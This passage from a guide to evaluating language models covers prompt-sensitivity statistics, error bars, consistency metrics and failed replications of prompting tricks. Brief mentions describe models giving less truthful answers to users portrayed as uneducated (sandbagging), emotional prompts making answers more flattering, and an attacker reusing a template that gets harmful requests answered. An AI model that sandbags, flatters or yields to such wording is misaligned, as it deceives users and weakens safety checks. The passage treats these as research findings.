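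Many studies use a smaller set chosen by rule. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes two common ones. One consists of the original ordering and its reverse. With four options, this moves the correct answer between only two positions. The other consists of the four rotations, in which every option moves along by one place each time and the last goes to the front or the first to the end:

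| Set | Orderings |
|---|---|
| Original and reverse | ABCD, DCBA |
| Four rotations | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC |
| Four orderings that also balance neighbors | ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB |

The letters here stand for the contents of the options, not their labels. The rotations put every option in every position once, so a model that favors the first position gains no advantage on average. But they do not balance which option comes directly before which. A comes directly before B in three of the four rotations but never directly after it. If a model tends to choose a correct answer less often when it follows a similar wrong one, the rotations can't average that out. The last set in the table also has four orderings and puts every option in every position once, but it also puts each option directly before every other option exactly once.

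Recent models are still sensitive to the order of the answers. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) tested several ways of asking multiple-choice questions on GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, and found that accuracy and sensitivity to ordering could change independently. On MMLU, a two-stage prompt made GPT-4.1 mini's answers much less dependent on the ordering without significantly changing its accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

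The effect of answer order is harder to measure when there are more options. Twelve options have about 479 million orderings, so a researcher has to sample them. *Maya a1* (2026) examines models that select an option directly instead of writing an answer token by token. An earlier test used six orderings of each of 270 twelve-option items. The correct answer appeared in each position only about 135 times, so the researchers switched to 24 random orderings per item, which gave about 540 observations per position.

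With the larger sample, the oldest model's accuracy differed by 10.1 points between its best and worst positions. The newest model's accuracy differed by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant, but its answers to 10.7% of the items changed when the ordering changed. A model can therefore give unstable answers to particular items even if it has no general preference for any position.

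The number of orderings matters even more when the claim is about the worst case. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines worst-case accuracy as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every possible ordering, and estimates it from a subset. If a model fails an item in one of its 24 orderings, four orderings drawn at random would miss the failure 83% of the time. A small sample therefore tends to make a model look more robust than it is. The study also found that order sensitivity grew with the number of options and over a series of decisions.

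The order of worked examples in a prompt can also vary. Eight examples can appear in 40,320 orders, and running them all would be pointless for most purposes. The researcher can instead draw a new order for each item, which spreads the effect of order across the items, just as drawing a new template for each item spreads the effect of the template. If the study must use one order throughout, as when a company tests a fixed prompt, the result applies only to that order. The choice of examples can also affect the score, and shuffling the same eight does not measure that effect.

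## Reporting spreads as well as means

A study with several templates produces several scores, and most papers reduce them to a mean with an error bar. The bar may show either how much the scores vary between templates or how precisely the study has measured their mean, and charts often lack a label to distinguish the two.

### Three bars for the same data

Suppose a researcher measures the gain from adding "Read every option before you answer" in ten templates. Each template has thousands of items, so the choice of items adds almost no noise. In percentage points, the gains are −5, −3, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, with a mean of 2. The researcher could draw any of these bars around that mean:

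| Bar | Calculation | Extent of the bar | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.8 points | −2.8 to 6.8 | How much the gain varies from one template to another |
| Standard error | 4.8 / √10 = 1.5 points | 0.5 to 3.5 | How far the mean would typically move with ten new templates |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.26 × 1.5 = 3.5 points each way | −1.5 to 5.5 | Which average gains are compatible with the data |

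The confidence interval includes zero, and the sentence lowered accuracy in four of the ten templates. The standard-error bar does not include zero, so a reader could easily conclude from it that the sentence helps.

Testing more templates would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the losses. With 40 templates and the same pattern of gains, the interval would run from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The improvement would be significant, but accuracy would still fall with 16 of the templates. Someone who plans to write one new template needs a prediction interval, which is wider because it allows for the variation between templates as well as the uncertainty in the mean. With the original ten templates, it runs from −9.5 to 13.5 points.

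Readers often misinterpret unlabelled error bars. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* (2026), 27% of students described error bars as standard deviations and 25% said they showed a range. Only 6% mentioned standard errors and 2% mentioned confidence intervals.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo) finds that AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error, often without labeling them. In a large sample, such a bar has about a 68% chance of covering the true mean. With three observations, the number of templates some studies use, the chance is only 58%, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (2014). *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) recommends 95% confidence intervals for charts and says that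 many authors choose the standard error to make their data look less variable.

Overlap between error bars is also a poor test of significance. When two independent scores have equally long bars that just touch, the p-value for their difference is about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals. These values do not apply when both conditions use the same items, because separate bars ignore the pairing. The researcher should then plot the difference with its own interval. With only ten templates, the plot can also show each template's gain as a dot, which makes the four losses visible.

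Under greedy decoding, error bars showing variation between repeated runs have little or no length. Harvard University's *On the use of Error bars* lists rules that Cumming, Fidler and Vaux published for biologists in 2007. One rule is to use error bars only for independently repeated experiments, not for replicates.

### Why the range is a poor summary

Many papers on prompt sensitivity report the range, the gap between the best and worst templates, which is 15 points in the example. The range is easy to understand, but it tends to grow as researchers try more templates, as does the 76-point maximum from Sclar and colleagues.

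For normally distributed results, statisticians can calculate the expected range. SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula for *n* results with a standard deviation of 1:

expected range = ∫ [1 − (1 − Φ(*x*))ⁿ − Φ(*x*)ⁿ] d*x*

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that one result is below *x*. All *n* results are above *x* with probability (1 − Φ(*x*))ⁿ and below it with probability Φ(*x*)ⁿ, so the expression in brackets is the probability that *x* falls between the smallest and largest results. Integrating it over all *x* gives the average distance between them.

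O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants*, which lists values factories use to monitor production, gives an average range of 2.326 standard deviations for five results and 3.078 for ten. For 100 results, the formula gives 5.0. If template scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average range will be about 12 points with five templates and about 25 with 100.

Ranges from studies with different numbers of templates are not directly comparable, because the expected range grows with the number of templates. Suppose one paper reports a range of 12 points across five templates and another reports 15 points across 100. Dividing each range by its expected size in standard deviations gives standard deviations of about 5.2 and 3.0 points, so the model in the first paper is probably more sensitive to wording. This conversion is rough, since it assumes a normal distribution and uses only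 the two most extreme templates, and it is unnecessary when a paper reports the standard deviation.

Reporting only the best template causes a similar problem. With 11 templates, the expected range of scores is 3.17 standard deviations, so by symmetry the best template is on average half that, about 1.6 standard deviations, above the mean. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the best template scores about 8 points above the mean on average. EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method that adds one of 11 emotional sentences to a prompt, has published results that include figures for the best sentence.

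### Spread that comes from too few items

Part of any observed spread comes from the limited number of items. Even if a model would have the same accuracy with each of ten templates across the whole question universe, each template suits some items better than others, so their scores on a particular set of 100 items will differ.

With 100 items and the interaction variance of 0.08 from the earlier budget example, the standard deviation of these differences is √(0.08/100), or 2.8 points. The scores of ten equally good templates would span almost 9 points on average, which a researcher could mistake for sensitivity to prompts. The best of 11 would beat the average by about 4.5 points by chance. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation would be 0.9 points, and the scores of ten templates would span less than 3 points on average.

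The researcher corrects the observed variance of the template scores by subtracting the interaction variance divided by the number of items, as in the earlier estimate of the template variance. With the same 100 items in every template, an observed standard deviation of 5 points gives a corrected variance of 0.0025 − 0.0008 = 0.0017 and a corrected standard deviation of 4.1 points. To estimate the interaction variance from the same data, the researcher takes each score, subtracts its template's mean and its item's mean, and adds the overall mean. The estimate is the sum of the squared results divided by (*p* − 1)(*n* − 1), for *p* templates and *n* items.

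If each template has its own 100 items, differences in item difficulty add to the noise, so the researcher subtracts the total variance of the scores divided by 100, which is 0.0020 in this example, from the observed variance between templates. An observed standard deviation of 5 points would shrink to 2.2.

The corrected variance can be negative, which means the observed spread is no larger than noise would produce. A positive value may also result from noise. With ten equally good templates and the same 100 items, the observed standard deviation would exceed 3.9 points about 5% of the time.

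The scores of individual templates need a correction too, because the lowest-scoring template probably scored low partly by chance. In the first example, 0.0017/0.0025, or 68%, of the observed variance comes from real differences between templates. If a template scored 10 points below the mean, the best estimate is that it is 6.8 points worse than average. But shrinking every deviation by this factor makes the templates look more alike than they are. To estimate percentiles, the researcher can instead multiply each deviation by the square root of 0.68, or 0.82.

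The correction also affects how many templates appear to lose accuracy. If the ten gains at the start of this section had come from only 100 items per template, item noise might account for a variance of 0.0014, as in the earlier pilot. The standard deviation of the true gains would then be 3.1 points instead of 4.8. If the true gains were normally distributed with a mean of 2 points, the sentence would lower accuracy in about a quarter of templates rather than four out of ten.

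### Other summaries and what they answer

The mean and standard deviation describe a roughly normal distribution well, but some questions need another summary.

| Question | Summary | In the ten-template example |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the sentence help on average? | Mean gain | 2 points |
| What happens with a fairly unlucky template? | 10th percentile of the gains | about −4 points |
| What was the worst result? | Lowest gain | −5 points |
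| How often does the sentence help at all? | Share of templates with a gain | 6 out of 10 |
| Which answers can users rely on however they ask? | Share of items right under every wording | needs the score of every item |

A percentile has an advantage over the worst result because it does not keep falling as the researcher adds templates. For a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, however many templates there are. The worst of ten templates is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 100 is 2.5 below. However, without assuming a particular distribution, a researcher needs about three times as many templates to estimate the 10th percentile as precisely as the mean.

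The share of templates with a gain is easy to understand, but it is imprecise with few templates. If six out of ten templates show a gain, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%. Item noise can also make a small gain look like a loss. With an item-noise variance of 0.0014, a template with a true gain of 1 point would show a loss about 40% of the time.

The worst template's score can be fairly high even when the model answers few items correctly under every template. Suppose two templates each score 70% on the same 100 items, but the model fails 30 items with one template and a different 30 with the other. The worst template's score is 70%, but the model answers only 40% of the items correctly under both.

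Faghih and colleagues define three kinds of accuracy over paraphrases in their July 2026 paper. Strict accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every wording, expected accuracy is the average across wordings, and best-case accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had a strict accuracy of 58.5%, an expected accuracy of 73.7% and a best-case accuracy of 85.7%. It therefore answered about 27% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others.

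Models with similar expected accuracy can differ in strict and best-case accuracy. Qwen3 14B in reasoning mode had an expected accuracy of 74.3%, close to GPT-4.1's, but its strict accuracy was higher, at 64.8%, and its best-case accuracy was lower, at 78.8%. The comparison is rough because the figures cover 405 questions for GPT-4.1 and only 293 for Qwen3.

Strict accuracy has the same weakness as the range, because it can only fall as the researcher adds wordings. If a model answers a question correctly in 90% of all possible wordings, it has a 59% chance of answering five random wordings correctly, a 35% chance with ten and a 12% chance with twenty. In their October paper, Faghih and colleagues solve this by fixing the number of wordings. Reliable@5 is the chance that the model answers all five randomly chosen wordings of a question correctly, averaged over the questions, and Access@5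 is the chance that it answers at least one correctly.

If a researcher tests *m* wordings of a question and *c* succeed, the estimate of Reliable@5 is the number of ways to choose five successful wordings divided by the number of ways to choose any five of the *m*. With eight successes out of ten, this is 56/252, or 0.22. Access@5 is 1, because any five of the ten wordings include at least one success.

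Among 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy across wordings differed by at most 2 points, 53% had one model ahead on Reliable@5 and the other ahead on Access@5. Arithmetic partly explains these reversals. With two wordings, the chance that both succeed plus the chance that at least one succeeds always equals twice the average accuracy, so if two models have exactly the same average, whichever is ahead on one measure must be behind on the other. In eight pairs, though, both differences were statistically significant. In the largest reversal, on MMLU, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

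These measures can also show effects that the mean understates. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by 3.0 points on average but lowered the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points.

Sampling one wording repeatedly doesn't give the same information as varying the wording. In a test at a temperature of 0.7, Faghih and colleagues compared five samples of one wording with one sample of each of five wordings. The chance that all five answers were right was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower with five wordings, depending on the model and benchmark.

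*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) required models to be consistent across both repeated runs and variants of a question. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four closely related tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently.

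Much of that drop comes from requiring several successes. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, will all be right only 89% of the time. The benchmark also kept only seed prompts on which at least one of five models had already made an error, so the 86% does not estimate reliability on easy tasks in general. But it is a useful warning against assuming that a model that scores 97% can do such tasks every time.

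### When the mean is enough

The mean is the right summary for someone who has to handle many wordings and cares about how many answers are right overall. If a company's customers phrase their questions in their own ways, mean accuracy estimates the share of answers that will be right, provided that the tested wordings resemble the customers'. A few bad wordings matter only in proportion to how often customers use them. The mean is also the easiest summary to estimate, and it often suffices for ranking models that are far apart, since Lunardi and colleagues found fairly stable rankings across paraphrases.

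A company that will build one template into its product should instead test that template. If it picks the best of several templates, it should choose using one set of items and measure the score on another, so that chance successes on the first set don't inflate the result.

For safety claims, the lower tail usually matters more than the mean. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests in nine templates and half of them in the tenth. Its mean refusal rate is 95%, but an attacker can use the tenth template every time and get answers to half of their requests. Even the refusal rate on the worst tested template is only a limited guarantee, because an attacker can search for wordings that the researcher never tried. The mean is still useful for, say, estimating how often ordinary users will come across harmful answers by accident.

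A paper can easily report both the mean and the spread. The mean and its confidence interval describe average performance, and a table with each template's score lets readers calculate the other summaries themselves.

### What papers report and what they should

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

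Bean and colleagues' original count includes papers that gave only an uncertainty estimate, so the share with a statistical test may be lower than this figure. Other writers often repeat the figure as the share with a test, and Bean and colleagues also describe it that way in their recommendations. The figure is also approximate, because agreement was moderate when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers (0.52 across all the review questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers new benchmarks, not experiments on prompts, and it ends in 2024. More recently, ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* still describes the adoption of statistical methods as uneven.

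Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers justify their sample size in terms of power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. A study with greedy decoding should report:

- the exact model, the decoding settings and the share of scores that changed in a small repeat test
- the number of different items, templates and orderings, how the researcher chose them, and the minimum detectable effect
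- the mean difference between conditions with a labelled 95% confidence interval, and whether that interval covers new items, new templates or both
- the standard deviation across templates, before and after correction for item noise
- the result for every template, including those where the effect changed sign
- the number of wordings behind any worst-case, best-case or consistency figure
- the number of unreadable answers in each template and condition
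- a data file with the score of every item in every template, ordering and condition

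## Prompting effects that failed to replicate

Researchers have reported that language models answer better when the prompt includes an emotional appeal, gives the model an expert role, or tells it to think step by step. Several of these effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers retested them.

### What counts as a failed replication

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) distinguishes replication, which collects new data, from reproduction, which reanalyzes the original data. Under greedy decoding, rerunning the original prompts on the original model is closer to reproduction, because it should return the same answers. A rerun can expose a mistake in the analysis, but if a sentence added to the prompt happened to help on the original items, it will help again. A replication needs new items, new templates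 or a new model.

A nonsignificant retest does not always contradict the original study. Suppose the original found a gain of 10 points. If a retest finds a gain of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +11, the true gain could still be 10. If another finds a gain of 1 point with an interval of −1 to +3, a gain of 10 is no longer plausible, so only this second retest is a failed replication.

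There are four common causes:

| Cause | What happened in the original study | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The sampled items happened to favor the effect | Test many new items with the same model and template |
| Selective reporting | The researchers reported the best of several results | Recalculate the average from all the results |
| One wording | The effect occurred only with the template they used | Test many templates |
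| A changed model | The effect was real, but newer models lack it | Test the original model again, if it is still available |

More than one cause can apply. The retest can also be at fault, if it has too little power or measures something else.

Statistical significance can change even when researchers repeat a study on the same items. *RCCM* (2026) compared a full and a concise reasoning prompt on 60 questions, using two models and two limits on answer length, then collected all the answers twice more at temperature zero. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the Phi model's gain from the concise prompt was significant both times. With 4,096 tokens, the original study had found no net difference, and both new collections showed gains that were not significant after correction for multiple tests. About 8% of the new answers differed from the originals in correctness. With only 60 items, a few such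 changes can determine whether a result is significant.

### How EmotionPrompt reached 115%

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They tried adding 11 emotional sentences to prompts, including "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure". They tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 24 simple tasks from Instruction Induction, such as making a word plural, and 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

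The table shows their scores, averaged over the six models. Instruction Induction scores are percentages of correct answers. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of human experts. Some of the prompts came from APE, a program that writes prompts.

| Tasks and prompts | No emotional sentence | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
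| Instruction Induction, human-written, with five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Instruction Induction, APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Instruction Induction, APE, with five worked examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Both headline figures match averages of the last column. The best sentence improved the score by 7.0%, 9.2%, 7.4% and 8.4% in the four Instruction Induction rows, an average of 8.0%, and by 17% and 213% in the two BIG-Bench rows, an average of 115%. The best of 11 sentences will beat the average sentence partly by chance, so these figures overstate what a user could expect.

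Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the improvement using the average emotional sentence and got 4.42% for BIG-Bench and 2.58% overall. The 2.58% matches the increase in the combined scores from the three rows with human-written prompts, from 109.78 without an emotional sentence to 112.61 with an average one.

Their recalculation therefore also leaves out the APE prompts, which matters for BIG-Bench. Averaging the percentages as Li and colleagues did, but using the average emotional sentence, gives an improvement of 2.2% for Instruction Induction and 61% for BIG-Bench. Nearly all of the 61% comes from the last row, where the score rose from 2.39 to 5.20. GPT-4 gained the most there, from 6.70 to 14.67, but it scored 22.69 with the human-written prompts and no emotional sentence. On this evidence, adding an emotional sentence partly made up for some very poor prompts and did little for ordinary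 ones.

Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all the models. But when scores are averaged over the sentences tested, three of the six models did worse on Instruction Induction with human-written prompts and no worked examples. GPT-4's score fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

They report similar success on TruthfulQA, with average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness across three models. These figures match the percentage-point gains when the best sentence is chosen separately for each model and measure. For ChatGPT, the sentence with the highest informativeness (94%) had the lowest truthfulness (61%, compared with 75% for the original prompt), so no single sentence achieved both gains. Averaged over all 11 sentences, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

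The paper also includes a study in which 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt. Ratings were 10.9% higher with the sentence. But GPT-4 answered each question only once in each condition, so the sample contains 30 pairs of answers, however many people rated them.

Most of EmotionPrompt's apparent success on the automatically scored tasks was therefore due to selective reporting. The original paper includes all the averages needed to see this.

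Temperature may also have mattered. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the main tests. When they tried five temperatures on eight tasks, the benefit of EmotionPrompt grew with the temperature. A study with greedy decoding should therefore find a smaller effect than the main tests did.

### Later tests of emotional prompts

Joshi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Sticks and Stones*, ran 28,000 trials on five leading models from 2026. They compared positive, negative and neutral prompts on four reasoning benchmarks, with the positive and negative prompts written at three levels of intensity. Accuracy with positive and negative prompts differed by 0.04 points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42).

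Praise and threats had almost the same effect in that comparison, but EmotionPrompt's claim is about the difference between emotional and neutral prompts. Here neutral prompts reached 88.9% accuracy, and both kinds of emotional prompt scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower. The p-value was about 0.02, or 0.06 after correction for multiple tests. The uncorrected value implies a 95% interval of roughly −2.5 to −0.2 points. An 8% relative improvement would have been a gain of about 7 points, which the data clearly rule out for these prompts and models.

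The sample is smaller than the number of trials suggests. The 4,000 neutral trials cover 20 combinations of model and benchmark, or 200 items per combination if each item had one neutral trial. The 28,000 trials would then come from about 800 different items. The study's mixed model has random intercepts for items and models but no random slopes, so it assumes that emotional wording affects all of them equally. The interval probably understates the uncertainty about new items and models, but even an interval three times as wide would exclude a 2-point difference between positive and negative prompts.

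Joshi, Sharma and colleagues attribute Li and colleagues' original result to an estimate from only 13 to 20 items. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper's appendix, which lists 100 items for most tasks. Only a few tasks were that small, such as rewriting sentences in formal language (15 items). Vaugrante and colleagues similarly criticize the original for using only 45 tasks, although each task contained multiple items. Small samples would have made the best sentence look better in those few small tasks, but they explain the headline figures less well than selective reporting does.

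In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding and put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question. Most changes in accuracy across six benchmarks were small, and no emotion was consistently the best. On GSM8K's 1,319 arithmetic problems, the largest gain for any of four models was 0.5 points and the largest loss was 1.8. When they also paraphrased the question, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 7.8 points, so rewording the question had a larger effect than adding emotion.

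The sentences in that study describe the user's feelings ("I feel like crying over this mess"), whereas those in EmotionPrompt mostly encourage the model or stress the importance of the task, so the result is evidence about emotional wording in general more than a direct test of the original 11 sentences. Zhao and colleagues also trained a program to choose an emotion for each question, and its choices worked better than the average fixed emotion, so some questions may benefit from a particular emotional sentence even if the average effect is close to zero.

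Later studies have had mixed results. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, report that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more flattering. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable and that supportive ones made answer quality more variable. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that threats and offers of money had no meaningful effect on difficult academic benchmarks. Performance on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers could not predict which questions would benefit.

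### Five techniques retested at temperature zero

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues retested EmotionPrompt and four other techniques on six models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They picked 150 items by hand from each of five reasoning benchmarks to avoid errors and ambiguous questions. They set the temperature to zero and ran every item once in each condition. For EmotionPrompt, they chose one of the technique's sentences at random for each item.

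| Technique | Addition to the prompt | Original result | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy 35.9% higher on average | No average change (p = 0.80) |
| ExpertPrompting | A description of an expert for the model to imitate | Better answers 48.5% of the time, as rated by GPT-4 | Accuracy 1% higher (p = 0.21) |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a very educated or uneducated user | Less truthful answers for uneducated users | Accuracy 0.1% higher for uneducated users |
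| EmotionPrompt | An emotional sentence | Scores 8% to 115% higher | Accuracy 1% higher (p = 0.74) |
| Re-reading | A second copy of the question | Accuracy 2.5% to 2.9% higher | Significant gains for the two Llama 3 models only |

The retest measured a different outcome from some of the original studies. The ExpertPrompting study measured the overall quality of answers, including their helpfulness, which a technique could improve without helping a model choose the right option. The original sandbagging study measured whether answers to TruthfulQA were truthful, while the retest measured accuracy on reasoning problems. In both cases, the retest shows that the effect did not extend to accuracy on these items, but not that the original measurement was wrong.

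Other studies support the result for expert roles. Wharton's *Research and Insights* summarizes a test in which descriptions such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult benchmarks. Telling the model it was a layperson or a young child often reduced accuracy. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could recognize psychological concepts in text. Expert roles improved the F1 score by an average of only 0.01. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

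### What the retest could detect

Vaugrante and colleagues' study had enough power to test some of the original claims but not others. They used a chi-squared test, which ignores the pairing of items. With 150 items per condition and accuracy near 70%, its minimum detectable effect is about 14 points. McNemar's test on the same answers could have detected a difference of about 10 points if the conditions disagreed on 20% of items, or 7 points if they disagreed on 10%.

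The largest gain from "Let's think step by step" was 8.67 points, for Llama 3 70B on a test of common sense. That is a net gain of 13 items out of 150, with a p-value of 0.14 in an unpaired test. The p-value in an exact paired test would depend on how many items improved and how many got worse. It would be 0.02 if 20 improved and 7 got worse, but about 0.08 if 30 improved and 17 got worse. The paper does not report these counts, so readers can't tell whether the gain was significant in a paired test.

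Even a significant gain in that one test would be weak evidence for the technique. Each technique was tested on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so one or two would produce significant results by chance even if the technique had no effect. The same model also lost 11.33 points on another benchmark with the instruction (p < 0.05), and that loss could be due to chance too.

The results pooled across all models and benchmarks are more informative. With 750 items and six models, each condition has 4,500 answers, and an unpaired test could detect a difference of about 2.4 points if accuracy is 80%. This figure is approximate because the six models answered the same items. Still, an average gain close to zero is strong evidence against an effect as large as 36% on these models and items.

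The re-reading result is less clear. The originally reported gains were 2.5% to 2.9%, but with 750 items, an unpaired comparison for one model can detect only gains of at least about 4 to 6 points. Claude 3 Opus improved by 2%, close to the original effect, but this was counted as no improvement in the retest because the p-value was 0.26. The gains for the two Llama 3 models were too consistent to attribute to chance, with p-values of about 0.0003 and 0.00001. The evidence therefore supports re-reading for these two models and is inconclusive for the others.

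### Did "think step by step" stop working?

A change in models could plausibly explain the result on step-by-step reasoning. Kojima and colleagues reported the original effect in 2022, using GPT-3 and other models of that generation. Many newer models write out their reasoning without being told to, and the retest allowed this by asking for the final answer after a marker. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it. The retest therefore compared some reasoning with more reasoning, while the original effect came from models that would otherwise have answered directly.

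GPT-3.5 complicates this explanation. It often answered without showing any reasoning, but the instruction did not significantly improve its accuracy either. However, it did benefit more than GPT-4o, and the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

The effect also depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' 2023 tests, the same instruction lowered GPT-4's score on the simple Instruction Induction tasks from 80.75% to 59.72%. A model doesn't need several steps to find the first letter of a word, and the scoring may have rejected longer answers.

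The retest therefore does not show that the 2022 result was false. A direct check would run the original models on new items. If those models are no longer available, a researcher could compare asking a newer model for only the final answer with asking it to reason first. The null result is more reliable as a guide to whether adding the sentence to a prompt helps today, because users would normally leave the model free to reason.

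### The winter break

In December 2023, users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy. Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, suggested that GPT-4 Turbo wrote less when told that the month was December, perhaps because people write less before the holidays. He gave the model the same programming task with two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December.

Lynch collected 477 answers for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, a difference of 5%. A t-test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. Lynch's post does not give the temperature, but the p-value implies that the answers had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so the model was probably sampling them.

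The result spread quickly in the press, and TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break' as GPT-4 Turbo apparently learns from us* mentioned one successful reproduction. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes another attempt, with 80 answers per month, that found no significant difference. Critics also objected to the t-test because answer lengths might not follow a normal distribution.

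Neither criticism settles the question. With 477 answers per group, a t-test works well even if the lengths are fairly skewed. If the true difference was 212 characters, as Lynch found, a retest with 80 answers per month would have had only about 56% power to detect it.

A more serious problem with the design was that all 954 answers came from one task with one pair of dates, so they provide very little evidence about December in general. In CIO Dive, the computer scientist Matei Zaharia said that such a small difference could be due to chance. The tiny p-value makes chance in the sampling of answers a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out chance in the choice of prompt. Changing "May" to "June" might also have altered the average length by 5%.

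A proper test of the winter break hypothesis would use many programming tasks, several ways of stating the date and all 12 months. If the model produces less in December, that month should differ from the other 11 across most tasks. Without such a test, the hypothesis remains unproven, and the reported effect is most likely tied to one wording.

### Effects that held up

Some prompt changes have produced much more consistent results. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent each prompt twice in a single input. Most language models process text from left to right, so they handle the beginning of a question without any information about the end. By the second copy, the whole question is already in the model's context.

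The experiment covered seven models and seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks had two versions, one with the question first and one with the answer options first, which made 70 comparisons. Repetition won 47 of them and lost none. A difference counted as a win or a loss if McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.1, a less strict threshold than usual. If repetition had no effect, that threshold would produce about 3.5 wins and 3.5 losses, so chance cannot explain the result.

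The number of wins depends partly on the choice of tests. The researchers designed two of the benchmarks to show the value of repetition. In one, the model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. On multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, an unusual order in which the model processes the options without the question as context.

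Leviathan and colleagues also tested whether prompt length alone would improve accuracy. They padded the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated prompt, and accuracy did not improve.

The benefit of repeating the prompt nearly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step. Repetition then helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They suggest that models often restate the question when they reason, which would make a second copy redundant. This may also explain why re-reading did not clearly help GPT-4o and several other models in Vaugrante and colleagues' study, where the models were free to reason before answering, but it does not explain why the Llama 3 models improved. Leviathan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shaier that found no gain from repeating only the question. The evidence for repetition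 is strongest when a model receives the entire prompt twice and answers directly.

Prompts can also reliably change how much work a model does. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 programming tasks. The models worked as agents, reading files and running tests on their own. The researchers, who work for the company PointFive, registered their hypotheses in advance and set aside eight tasks to check the main findings.

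The open models used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens when instructed to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. This effect replicated on the eight reserved tasks. Instructions to think deeply increased reasoning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and demands for certainty by 1.3 to 1.9. Restating the task had almost no effect, so prompt length was not the cause. The effects did not depend on a particular wording either, since all four paraphrases of three instructions increased reasoning on every model tested.

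These effects are easier to replicate than a 2- or 3-point gain in accuracy, because the instruction is a direct request for more work and an increase of at least 140% is detectable even with a few dozen tasks.

The extra reasoning did not help the agents succeed. Across 225 matched sets of runs, they completed 96.5% of tasks with the ordinary prompt and 95.2% when they had to develop several approaches. Results differed between the two conditions in 39 sets and were better with the ordinary prompt in 26 of them, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.05.

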